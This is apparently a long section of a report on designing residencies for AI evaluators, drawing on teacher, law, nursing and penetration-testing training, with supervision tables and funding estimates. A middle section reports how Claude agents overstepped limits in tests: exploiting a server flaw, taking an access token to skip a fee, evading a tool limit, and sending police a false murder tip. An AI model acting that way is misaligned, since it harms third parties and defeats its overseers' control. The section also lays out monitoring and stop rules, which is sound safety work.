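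Two other studies from Texas show why the comparison group matters. Rhodes and Marder (2024), in *Measuring the value of teachers from traditional certification pathways in Texas*, found that pupils learned more with teachers from traditional university programmes than with teachers from alternative routes. Deneault and Riehl (2026), in *Should States Reduce Teacher Licensing Requirements?*, studied a policy that let for-profit companies train teachers. These teachers were less effective than those with standard training and left sooner, but they often replaced uncertified teachers who were even less effective, so the policy had no net effect on pupils' achievement. A funder of AI evaluators should likewise ask who would do the testing without the new programme. If the answer is people with no training in evaluation, even a mediocre residency might be an improvement.

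Most studies agree that residency graduates stay longer, but they may not be more likely to stay at the same school. The US Department of Education's Institute of Education Sciences followed new teachers in six districts from spring 2012 to autumn 2013. Its *Implementation Evaluation of Teaching Residency Programs* reports that 82 percent of residency graduates stayed in the same district, compared with 72 percent of other teachers in similar posts. But about 61 percent of each group stayed in the same school. An AI residency might similarly keep people in the field without keeping them at the organisation that trained them, which would suit a foundation better than a host hoping to recruit them.

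Retention is also a poor substitute for skill. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes research on schemes that recruit teachers locally. The researchers advise policymakers to put pupils' achievement ahead of retention when the two conflict, because an ineffective teacher affects pupils every year, while a departure disrupts them once. An AI evaluator who stays for ten years and keeps overlooking the same kind of flaw could do more harm than one who leaves after two.

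Better evidence may be slow to arrive. IES's *Evaluation of Teacher Residency Programs* describes a $7.8 million study of about 160 programmes, but the contract for the study was cancelled in February 2025. The researchers would have surveyed and interviewed programme directors and asked districts about the graduates, which would not have settled whether residencies train better teachers.

### Longer practice and better supervision

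In *Links Among Teacher Preparation, Retention, and Teaching Effectiveness*, Ronfeldt (2021) reviewed the large quantitative studies of teacher training and found that trainees who spent longer practising in schools felt better prepared and tended to stay in teaching longer, but were not more effective. In one Chicago study, trainees with more hours of practice felt readier to teach, but neither the teachers supervising them nor the people who rated their lessons in their first year of work saw a difference.

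Similarly, trainees who took more courses felt better prepared, but the studies found no consistent improvement in their pupils' results. Adding six months to a placement or a third term to a master's programme may therefore make AI evaluators more confident without making them better at finding flaws.

The quality of supervision seems to matter more. In ten studies in Ronfeldt's review, trainees with more effective supervising teachers taught better or felt readier to teach. Trainees tended to do well on the same measures as their supervisors. An evaluator who is excellent at breaking safeguards may therefore pass on that skill without teaching a trainee much about statistics.

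Experiments make it less likely that trainees with good supervisors do better simply because good trainees seek those supervisors out. In one, researchers ranked placements by the supervising teacher's record and the school's, then randomly assigned trainees to more or less promising ones. Trainees in the more promising placements received higher ratings and improved faster. The researchers could not tell whether the teacher or the school was responsible.

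*Improving Student Teachers' Feelings of Preparedness to Teach* (Ronfeldt, Bardelli and colleagues, 2019) describes a second experiment, which focused on the mentor teachers. The researchers gave randomly chosen districts in Tennessee lists of their most effective and experienced teachers to recruit as mentors. Those districts recruited better mentors, and their trainees felt better prepared. This is weaker evidence of better teaching than it sounds, because the Chicago study found no relationship between feeling prepared and first-year ratings.

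Training can also make people better supervisors. In a small trial, 14 of 28 supervising teachers received 30 hours of training in coaching, and outside assessors gave their trainees' teaching higher ratings. An AI residency could offer similar training, since 30 hours is less than one working week for each supervisor.

Coaching improves simulated practice too. Cohen and colleagues had trainee teachers practise managing disruptive behaviour with computer avatars. Trainees coached between sessions later handled it much better than those who only reflected on their own performance. In a follow-up on giving pupils feedback on their ideas, the coached group did better by more than one standard deviation. Both results are randomised, but the researchers measured performance in the simulator, and there is less evidence that such gains carry over to real classrooms.

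The placement should also resemble the later job. Ronfeldt describes several studies in which new teachers did better when their pupils were in the same age group as those they had taught in training, or similar to them. But *Disconnected Development?* (2021) found that only 27 percent of first-year teachers in Washington State taught the grade they had trained in. A trainee who spends a year testing a hospital's chatbot might be similarly unprepared to test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities in biology.

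*Exploring the Impact of Student Teaching Apprenticeships on Student Achievement* (2020) compared the same teachers in years with and without a trainee, and its results may reassure hosts. Hosting a trainee had no measurable average effect on pupils' scores that year and a modest positive effect in later years, perhaps because the teachers learned something from having to explain their work.

### A law school that replaced the bar exam

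The most impressive immediate result comes from a programme inside a university, the Daniel Webster Scholar Honors Program at the University of New Hampshire. It takes up the last two years of a three-year law degree and admits 24 students a year. Students argue simulated cases, work with real clients and judges, and take placements outside the school. A bar examiner, who normally assesses candidates for a licence to practise, reviews each student's work repeatedly throughout the programme. Students who meet the standard can join the bar without sitting the usual two-day exam.

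*Ahead of the Curve* (Gerkman and Harman, 2015) compared 69 of these students in their final semester with 123 lawyers who had left law school within the previous two years. Each interviewed an actor playing a client whose brother had died without a will. The actor rated the interview, and the researchers counted how many relevant facts the interviewer had learned.

| Result of the interview | Webster students | New lawyers |
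|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 5 | 3.76 | 3.11 |
| Actor would probably return to this lawyer (4 or 5 out of 5) | 56% | 25% |
| Average share of relevant facts learned | 89% | 69% |
| Learned every relevant fact | 51% | 16% |

The students were ahead by about 0.9 standard deviations on both the rating and the facts, a large difference. It can't be compared directly with Boston's 0.09, because that figure is measured against the spread of pupils' scores and this one against the spread among interviewers.

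Gerkman and Harman checked whether the programme's advantage came from admitting better students. They had law school admission test scores and class ranks for 160 of the participants. Together these explained only 2 percent of the variation in the actors' ratings, while being in the programme explained 18 percent. So the advantage does not seem to come from academic ability.

The graduates' advantage could still come from other kinds of selection. The programme interviews applicants and looks for interpersonal skills, responsibility and the ability to work with others, which are close to the qualities the actors rated. In focus groups, some bar examiners said the programme had made the graduates much better prepared, but also that these graduates "probably would have been successful anyway".

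The test may have favoured the students. Simulated client interviews are part of their programme, so they knew the format. The facts they had to discover also stayed nearly the same from 2009 to 2012, so students in later years could have heard about the case from earlier ones. The lawyers were volunteers who took the test during a practical skills course and had less reason to prepare. Gerkman and Harman did not design the original data collection, and advise caution about attributing the difference to the programme.

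Even so, a 20-point difference in the share of facts learned is large enough that some of it probably reflects training. If so, the result supports supervised practice but not the idea that it has to happen outside a university. The students learned in small classes, on simulated and real cases, from teachers who watched them more than once and told them what to improve.

That kind of teaching is labour-intensive. Participants in the focus groups thought the programme needed one examiner for every five students and no more than 24 students in a course. The programme also relies on judges and examiners who volunteer in a small state where they may later work with the graduates. AI evaluation is a small field too, so its practitioners may have a similar reason to help, but they are already in short supply.

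### Nurses and penetration testers

Hospitals also run residencies for newly qualified nurses, often lasting up to a year. Like doctors, these nurses have already finished their academic training, so the usual alternative to a residency is a shorter induction on the ward rather than more study.

Many evaluations of nurse residencies have no control group. They measure how confident new nurses feel at the start and end of the programme, or compare the hospital's staff turnover with earlier years. But almost any new nurse will feel more confident after a year on a ward, and turnover can fall because the hospital raises pay or other hospitals stop hiring. Even a well-controlled study of retention would not show whether the nurses noticed a deteriorating patient sooner. Researchers could test that by giving residents and other new nurses the same simulated emergencies, or by comparing their errors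 on similar wards.

The trade nearest to AI red-teaming is penetration testing, in which a client pays security specialists to try to break into its computer systems. People enter it through degrees, apprenticeships, junior posts and self-study, and many take a practical exam. The best known is the OSCP, run by the security training company OffSec. Candidates have almost 24 hours to break into a set of machines and another 24 to write a report on how they did it.

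The OSCP exam tests several skills an AI red-teamer also needs, including persistence and the ability to keep a record that someone else can follow. A university or a residency could use a similar exam without access to a developer's systems. But exam candidates know that a way in exists, whereas a working tester may face a secure system and has to decide when to stop looking.

Passing the exam is good evidence that a candidate could break into those machines on that day, but not necessarily that they will do good work for clients, which salaries and job titles don't measure either. A second team could measure it better by retesting the same systems and counting what the first tester missed. Researchers could then compare testers who had served an apprenticeship with equally experienced testers who had not. Clients might resist paying for two tests, but some already change suppliers regularly,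 so their old reports could provide part of the data.

### How well these results transfer to AI evaluation

The law students were better straight away, while Boston's teachers were worse at first and may have become better after several years. One reason could be that the Webster interview closely resembled the students' training, whereas the teachers had to produce results with a new class and no mentor. An AI residency that tested its graduates on exercises like its own would probably get results more like the law programme's, but those graduates might do less well in their first evaluation at another organisation.

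Selection may have exaggerated the benefit of training in the Webster programme, which chose students with good interpersonal skills who then did well on a test of those skills. Boston's residency was selective too, yet its graduates started out worse in maths. It selected for more than teaching ability, though, because the district also wanted a more diverse workforce and people who would stay. The programme was better at providing both.

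How far this evidence applies to AI depends on how similar the work is. The following comparison of typical work in each profession is based on judgement, not measurement.

| Profession | How soon mistakes come to light | How often similar cases recur | How quickly methods change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Loss of control at once, poor learning after months | Daily | Slowly |
| Law | A confused client at once, a bad contract perhaps after years | Often, within a specialty | Slowly |
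| Nursing | Often within hours or days | Many times a week | Gradually |
| Penetration testing | A failed attack at once, a missed flaw perhaps never | The same types of flaw, in different systems | Steadily, as software changes |
| AI evaluation | A failed attack at once, a missed flaw perhaps never | Some repeated tests, on models that keep changing | Sometimes within months |

Penetration testing is the closest match, especially for red-teamers, because both jobs give the same kind of feedback. Penetration testers probably get more repetition, because common software errors survive for years and a junior can learn to recognise them in one client's system after another, whereas an AI model's weaknesses may change with its next version.

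The comparison is weaker for evaluators who judge whether a developer's evidence supports a safety claim. Their work is more like a lawyer's advice on a disputed point, which the Webster interviews did not test. The interviews tested whether a student could put a client at ease and learn up to ten known facts, which is closer to testing whether an evaluator has asked a developer for the right documents.

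## A worked design for graded responsibility in AI evaluation

A funder can combine parts of several professions' training, since no single one suits AI evaluation. The 12-month residency described here is a hypothetical example, and its lengths, thresholds and supervision hours are estimates. It takes eight trainees, who either have a technical degree or pass an equivalent test on entry. It assumes that hosts can give them real systems to test.

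### The year and its supervision levels

Trainees spend the first two months on simulated systems. They look for faults that instructors have planted in old transcripts, close gaps in a badly configured test environment and calculate how uncertain a result is. They practise until they reach a fixed standard, as some residents do before they insert a central line in a patient. They then spend five months at an organisation that evaluates advanced models and five at one that uses AI, such as a hospital or bank. Each placement is long enough for a supervisor there to judge their work.

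The residency adapts its three levels of supervision from medicine:

- Direct supervision means that the supervisor watches the work as it happens and can stop it.
- Indirect supervision means that the trainee works alone, but the supervisor can respond within ten minutes and approves the result before anyone relies on it.
- Oversight means that the team can use the trainee's result at once, and the supervisor reviews it within two working days.

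Trainees move up separately for each activity, so one person might re-run tests under oversight but still need direct supervision to design a new test.

| Activity | Starting level | Evidence needed to move up | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run an existing test on a new model version | Direct | Five re-runs that a colleague can reproduce from the trainee's notes | Supervisor |
| Read transcripts and identify invalid runs | Direct | At least nine of ten planted faults found, with few false alarms | Supervisor and a second reader |
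| Red-team a system within an agreed scope | Direct | Three exercises with reproducible findings, sound severity ratings and no breach of scope | Two supervisors |
| Turn a threat into a new test | Direct | Two tests that work in a trial run and that a subject expert accepts as a fair stand-in for the harm | Supervisor and the subject expert |
| Run an agent test with access to outside systems | Direct, after observing two tests | Three well-run tests, one with a hidden fault in the set-up | Committee and the host's security lead |
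| Write up a result and defend it to the developer | Direct | Two reports that claim no more than the evidence supports, with reasons for each edit accepted or refused | Committee |
| Sign a conclusion on a release | Observation only | Independent written judgements on three releases, but no promotion within the year | Host's head of evaluation, after the residency |

These thresholds are low enough for a trainee to reach in a year, so meeting one is only modest evidence of competence. A trainee who finds all ten of ten planted faults could still be missing up to 26 percent of similar faults, by the usual 95 percent confidence bound (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Supervisors should therefore keep planting faults in a trainee's ordinary work after promotion.

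A subject expert helps to judge new tests because technical trainees may measure the wrong thing without realising it. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that machine learning practitioners struggle to define real-world concepts clearly enough for a system or test to use. For example, a programmer testing for dangerous medical advice might count alarming words and overlook a missing drug warning that a doctor would notice.

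The committee consists of three experienced evaluators and meets every three months. Independent trainees take up less staff time, which gives the host a reason to promote them early, so one member comes from outside the host. A trainee returns to direct supervision after breaching the scope of a test, and for the first piece of each kind of work at a new host.

Trainees never sign a release conclusion during the year. They write their own before seeing the supervisor's, and the supervisor signs. The committee could not judge whether a trainee is ready to sign alone, because there is so little feedback on whether such conclusions are right.

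### What Claude did on real websites

Tests that let an AI agent use outside systems need the strictest rules, because a mistake can affect people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several such mistakes, some on US government websites. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and worked around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits in one of their own tools.

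In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message the model sent through the police tip form, in which it claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or do anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

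The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about it until then. The police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They called the delay unacceptable. One of the four cases in which Claude broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests took longer to find. It dates from January 2026, and Anthropic identified it only in August.

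Some of the other cases involved much more technical skill. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file it asked for, used the script to copy the script's code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. It did this while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, so a residency would also need rules for the agents trainees use in everyday work.

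Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world impact and that most were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that, in testing, blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weaker evidence of how the tools would handle new ones.

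Officials also now expect more of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them. After Anthropic briefed the White House, officials said that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models. Before a trainee's first live test, a host would therefore need to decide who is responsible for notifying affected parties.

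The published accounts do not mention a trainee, and an experienced evaluator could easily have left the same gap in the instructions. Still, some medical safeguards might have helped, probably most of all the rule that residents must know the limits of their authority and when to call a supervisor. Under a similar rule requiring a human to approve anything the agent sent to another person, the agent would have needed approval before submitting the tip form. Software would have to enforce the rule, because Claude worked around restrictions in several of the other cases.

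Direct supervision would have helped less than it does in a hospital. A senior doctor can watch a resident insert five central lines, but evaluators may run a test thousands of times. If a model submits a false form once in every 1,000 runs, a supervisor who watches the first 20 has only a 2 percent chance of seeing it. Prompt review afterwards would not have prevented the tip either, but a daily check of outgoing forms could have alerted the police in July.

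Hospitals also hold regular morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors discuss cases that went badly. A residency could do the same with published incidents. For an incident involving Claude, the supervisor could give trainees the list of things Claude was told not to do, withhold the outcome, and ask which harmful action the list still allowed.

### One agent test from start to finish

Suppose a trainee in the eighth month of training works at a hospital whose purchasing department wants to know whether an AI agent can compare the prices of medical supplies on 12 suppliers' websites without ordering anything. Copies of the websites would be safer, but prices and page layouts change daily, so the supervisor agrees to a live test. The supervisor still requires copies for testing what the agent does when a supplier hides its prices behind a login, because that part of the test is meant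 to tempt the agent into misbehaving.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices for organisations that test its unreleased models for hacking ability with reduced safeguards. Anthropic wrote them after finding that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A purchasing test is much less dangerous, but most of the practices suit it too. With a few additions, they give the supervisor five things to check before the first run:

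- **Scope:** The prompt names the 12 websites, permits searching and reading, and forbids logins, orders, forms and messages. Anthropic advises phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). In the July incidents, Claude had been told the second kind of thing when it was false, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real.
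- **Network:** A filter outside the agent's environment blocks every address except the 12 websites and the connection to the model. The trainee tries to open a forbidden address, and the supervisor watches the attempt fail.
- **Passwords and keys:** None are stored where the agent can reach them.
- **Solvability:** The trainee finds several of the prices by hand. If a task is impossible, an agent is more likely to look for a way around the rules.
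- **Monitoring:** The trainee stages a forbidden action on a copied website and confirms that the monitor blocks it and alerts a person.

Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model try to escape the test environment beforehand, without internet access and under close human supervision. In this design, the supervisor runs that exercise and the trainee watches.

The first five runs take place one at a time, with the supervisor and trainee both following the agent's actions. The agent then works in batches of 20 runs. After each batch, the trainee reads every transcript the monitor flagged and one in ten of the others. The supervisor stays in the room throughout, and the test stops if any of these things happens:

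- The agent tries to reach an address that is not on the list.
- It tries to log in, place an order, submit a form or send a message.
- It uses a password or access token that nobody gave it.
- A supplier's website slows down or goes offline.
- The monitor stops reporting.
- The trainee or the supervisor no longer understands what the agent is doing.

Either the trainee or the supervisor can stop the test, but only the supervisor can restart it. The trainee doesn't have to justify a stop, because someone afraid of looking foolish may wait too long.

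The same day, the trainee compares the network log with the list of permitted addresses. Reading transcripts is not enough, because an agent's own account may leave out a connection that the log records. The supervisor independently checks a sample of the log. If the agent has affected a supplier, the hospital tells the supplier that day. The trainee writes down anything surprising before hearing the supervisor's view. The supervisor records how much help the trainee needed and what level of supervision would suit the next test.

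The committee considers promotion after three such tests. In one, the supervisor secretly leaves a forbidden address open or switches off the monitor's alerts to see whether the trainee notices. That test uses copied websites, so nobody outside the hospital is harmed if the trainee misses the fault. A successful trainee moves to indirect supervision for tests of the same kind, but no trainee reaches the oversight level for live tests within the year, because a review two days later would come too late to stop an agent.

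This preparation might take two days for a test that runs in an afternoon. Having the supervisor do it alone would be faster, which will tempt a busy host, but the trainee would then learn only how to watch a test that somebody else has made safe.

### Protecting trainees from the work

Red-teamers sometimes have to write as a violent extremist would, or get a model to describe abuse and then record exactly what it produced. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that employers should treat the psychological effects of this work as a workplace safety problem. They distinguish red-teamers, who help create harmful material, from content moderators, who mostly review what other people made. They call the red-teamers' part in creating it "interactional labor".

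Pendse and colleagues argue from existing research, not from a trial or a new survey. They break red-teaming into four parts and match each with a profession that faces similar demands: actors play malicious people, therapists have to come to terms with their own part in a possible harm, conflict photographers document terrible events, and content moderators see disturbing material repeatedly. They then ask which of these professions' protective habits red-teamers could adopt.

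Some research supports the idea that harming a simulated person can be distressing. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. They showed physical signs of stress, but less strongly when the learner communicated only by text. In interviews and press accounts, red-teamers have described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

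This evidence doesn't show how common such harm is. People badly affected may be more likely to talk to a researcher or journalist, and red-teamers in an Anthropic study that Pendse and colleagues cite felt positively about their tasks. A residency would probably be riskier than an occasional exercise, because trainees would do the work for months and might be reluctant to complain to the person who decides their promotion.

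Pendse and colleagues recommend changes for organisations, and they add strategies for individuals because institutions reform slowly while workers need help now. They note that OpenAI's own account of its external red-teaming mentions mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) suggests preparing new staff with training material graded by severity. It also suggests software that makes realistic images look like drawings, so that testers can still identify the content with less distress.

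To apply these ideas, the model residency would start trainees on mild material and have them agree separately to each more severe category. They could refuse a category and still be eligible for promotion, but their final record would list the categories they had covered, since an employer needs to know. They would also have a counsellor who had signed the host's confidentiality agreement and would report nothing to the committee. Red-teamers often have to keep their findings secret, so without such a counsellor a trainee might be unable to tell even a therapist what was causing their nightmares.

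No trial has shown that these measures protect red-teamers, but they cost little compared with supervision. A programme could survey trainees anonymously before, during and after the year to learn whether the measures help.

### When AI agents do the junior work

Automation could spare trainees much of the distressing material, but it could also take away the routine work they learn from. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported that the agents speeding up the company's own research completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

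In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. OpenAI was describing AI research in general, but the first two activities in the model residency, re-running tests and reading transcripts, are also well-defined tasks. Agents already read transcripts on a scale that no team of people could match. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

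This creates two problems for a residency. Trainees who never read ordinary transcripts could reach the harder activities without knowing what a normal run looks like. Hosts would also have less reason to accept trainees. A junior evaluator's routine work used to offset part of the cost of supervision, but if an agent does that work faster, the host must pay for the training and gets little in return.

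Somebody has to check the AI agents that grade transcripts, and a residency can teach that in stages. A trainee might first grade 100 transcripts by hand. Next, the trainee would grade another set, compare the results with an agent's and explain every disagreement. After that, the agent would grade everything and the trainee would look for errors that the supervisor had planted. Finally, the trainee would decide how many of the agent's results to check and whether to accept the rest.

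That last decision takes some statistics. If an agent wrongly grades 2 percent of a large set of transcripts, a person who reads 50 at random has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one error (1 − 0.98^50). Reading 150 raises the chance to about 95 percent. The reader must also recognise the error, which is the harder skill and the one the earlier stages are meant to teach.

Experience at Anthropic suggests that checking takes effort and that people can do it badly. The company uses automated monitors to look for flaws in its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use too long. A trainee could practise on old warnings whose correct answers are now known, and would learn more from them than from a set in which every warning was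 right.

Zhang and colleagues also argue for using automation to build red-teamers' skill as well as to save time. They compare red-teaming with content moderation, where companies automated partly to cut costs, and moderators had to work faster without more support. An automated tool could instead generate variations on an expert's prompt and leave the tester to decide which new directions are worth exploring.

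They also argue that automation cannot fully replace human red-teamers, because some harms depend on local customs and context. That was a reasonable view in 2025, but agents have improved a lot since then, and a residency designed around it could soon be out of date. The committee should review the list of activities every six months and drop or shorten any that agents now do reliably. Trainees would still do each of these by hand a few times, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

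If agents eventually check other agents better than people can, this reply will fail too. Trainees would then need to move sooner to choosing what to test and deciding what the results justify. Supervisors' time is also hardest to replace in that work.

### How many trainees the field can supervise

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how many supervisors the model residency would need. If S supervisors can each give a hours a week, and each trainee needs h hours, the number of trainees they can support is:

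trainees = S × a ÷ h

This design assumes that each supervisor supervises for 10 hours a week, a quarter of a 40-hour job, and that each trainee needs fewer hours as supervision becomes less close. These hours are estimates and count only time that a supervisor could not spend on other work.

| Months | Main form of supervision | Supervisor hours per trainee per week | Trainees per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
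| 1–2 | Group teaching on simulated systems | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3–6 | Mostly direct | 10 | 1 |
| 7–9 | Direct and indirect | 6 | 1.7 |
| 10–12 | Mostly indirect | 4 | 2.5 |

Each trainee needs an average of 6.5 hours of supervision a week, which would allow about 1.5 trainees per supervisor. But if all eight trainees start together, they will need a total of 80 hours a week from the third month to the sixth, which requires eight supervisors. If the programme runs continuously, starting four trainees in January and four in July would reduce the peak to 64 hours, and seven supervisors would be enough.

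Each trainee would need about 300 hours of supervision over a 46-week year. Eight trainees would need 2,400 hours, equivalent to about 1.3 full-time evaluators who could otherwise be testing models. The loss would be serious for a small organisation. A six-person team like the one METR placed at Anthropic could supervise six trainees during the months of direct supervision, but this would take a quarter of its working time.

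A ratio close to one is not unusual for this field, since MATS has nearly as many mentors as fellows. But a weekly meeting takes a mentor far less time than the model residency would take a supervisor, who would spend most of the 10 hours watching the trainee work.

The calculation for the whole field depends on how many people are both able and willing to supervise, which nobody seems to know. If there were 50 and they all started together, they could train 50 people a year. If 30 percent of graduates became supervisors after two years of independent work, and no supervisor left, the programme could take 65 trainees in its fourth year and 95 in its sixth. A residency that opened in 2027 would therefore still be fairly small when the annual Illinois audits begin in 2028.

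Hosts could save supervisors' time by sharing simulated exercises between programmes, hiring research managers to handle schedules and paperwork, and having trainees in their last months watch beginners re-run tests, as senior residents oversee junior ones in hospitals. Assigning more trainees to each supervisor would be riskier, because the studies of teacher training suggest that the quality of supervision matters more than the length of the placement. A supervisor with two trainees in the direct phase would have to spend half the week on them or leave some of their work unwatched.

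## Training inside commercial deployments: access, cost, confidentiality and independence

Even with enough supervisors, a residency would need real systems for its trainees to work on, and the most advanced ones belong to companies with confidential information to protect. Hospitals also face financial and legal constraints, but over many decades they have developed arrangements for training doctors on real patients, whereas AI developers have few.

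### A teaching hospital and an AI developer

| | Teaching hospital | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the cases | Nobody owns the patients, and most medical knowledge is public | The developer owns the model and treats much of what it knows about it as a trade secret |
| Who consents | The patient | The developer, and users mainly by accepting terms of service |
| Who pays for training | Largely the public, plus the hospital | No settled source |
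| Who is liable for a trainee's mistake | The hospital and the attending, with insurance | Whoever the contract names, if it names anyone |
| Whom the supervisor serves | The patient | The developer, or an organisation that needs the developer's permission to work |

Ownership of what trainees learn probably matters most. A hospital loses nothing when a resident it taught to treat blood infections uses that skill at another hospital. But a competitor might pay for what a trainee learns about how a developer monitors its models, so the developer has a reason to teach as little as possible.

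Consent is a smaller problem, but a residency would still have to address it. Patients at a teaching hospital can usually see that a trainee is treating them, and can object. Someone who asks a chatbot about a divorce may have accepted terms that let the company's staff review conversations, without expecting a trainee from another organisation to read them. A residency could limit trainees to test transcripts, or to conversations from users who had agreed to let trainees read them.

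American teaching hospitals insure their residents, and the attending physician remains responsible for the patient. Outside testers of AI have had much less protection. Stanford's HAI institute assessed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. At a workshop in October 2024, according to Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, many speakers called for legal "safe harbours" for such researchers. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who had moved from penetration testing to AI, told the workshop that penetration testers have rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, while the process in AI was ad hoc. A residency would therefore need a written promise from each host not to sue over good-faith work, and insurance for harm to third parties.

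An attending physician's first duty is to the patient, even when the hospital would prefer a cheaper treatment. In AI evaluation, a supervisor is meant to protect mostly members of the public, whom they will never meet. The head of a developer's own red team answers to the developer. An outside evaluator has more freedom but still needs the developer to renew its access, and some of its work is mainly for the developer. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and comments that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Trainees could learn a great deal on such a project, but they would not learn how to deliver a finding the client does not want.

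### Who would pay for the posts

Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, is the largest public funder of residency posts, at more than $15 billion a year. Medicaid, the Department of Veterans Affairs and a programme for children's hospitals add more. Medicare makes two kinds of payment. The direct payment helps with salaries and teaching:

direct payment = cost per resident × number of residents × Medicare's share of the hospital's inpatient days

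The indirect payment recognises that patients tend to cost more to treat in teaching hospitals. It raises Medicare's payment for each inpatient stay by a percentage that depends on r, the number of residents per bed:

increase = 1.35 × [(1 + r)^0.405 − 1]

A hospital with one resident for every four beds therefore gets about 13 percent more. In 1997, Congress capped the number of posts that Medicare would fund at each existing teaching hospital, roughly at 1996 levels. Congress added 1,200 posts in laws passed in 2020 and 2022. Hospitals can train residents beyond the cap, but they have to fund the extra posts from other sources.

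AI evaluation has no equivalent of Medicare, a large public buyer that already pays for the service and can also pay for training. In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, lists sustainable funding among the things the field still has to develop. The Forum also describes people who combine technical AI knowledge with expertise in a field such as biosecurity as rare, and calls for dedicated training pathways. Developers therefore accept that somebody should train evaluators, but the report doesn't commit them to paying for it.

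Suppose that each trainee in the model residency costs $150,000 a year, made up of a $90,000 stipend and 300 hours of supervision at $200 an hour. Eight trainees would cost $1.2 million a year. These prices are assumptions, and a residency in San Francisco would probably have to pay more.

A levy on developers could help pay for training. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading company pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors so that no company could reward a friendly one. Koivula and Tlaie do not propose spending the money on training, but a tenth of one company's contribution could pay for 6 to 33 trainees a year.

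*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) records a similar proposal for a pooled industry fund, under the rule that "auditees can pay but not select". The speaker was most confident that any explicit policy would be better than drifting into dependence on the companies under audit. A residency would need to extend the rule to trainees, because a developer that could reject them might favour those least likely to cause trouble. The developer could still veto a trainee for a stated security reason, subject to appeal to the fund.

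A government could also pay for the residency, which would be simplest if it ran the programme itself. Philanthropists already support fellowships and could start a residency faster than a government or an industry fund, but a three-year grant is too short to sustain a profession.

### How many cases a trainee would see

Evaluators could also recover training costs through audit fees. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a basic outside audit of one advanced AI system would take several weeks to a few months and cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, and continuous oversight several million a year.

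If a basic audit takes 6 to 12 weeks, a trainee who works 48 weeks a year and joins one audit at a time can complete four to eight a year. Eight short audits at $300,000 and four long ones at $600,000 both come to $2.4 million, so a surcharge of about 6 percent would pay for the trainee. Training therefore adds little to the cost of the audits, if there is enough demand for them. Eight trainees, each on a different audit, would need between 32 and 64 audits a year. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, so several trainees would probably have to share each audit.

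ACGME requires general surgery residents to take part in at least 850 operations over five years, or about 170 a year, while an AI trainee would complete four to eight audits a year. At that rate, the trainee would need two and a half to five years to reach even 20, the number of central line placements that emergency medicine has required of its residents. In the five months that trainees in the model residency spend at an evaluation organisation, they would complete only two or three audits.

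Audits of companies that use AI are not necessarily shorter. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) describes a 14-week audit at the drug company AstraZeneca in late 2021. It took about 2,000 person-hours, although the auditors did not run technical tests on any individual model. A trainee could complete about three such audits a year.

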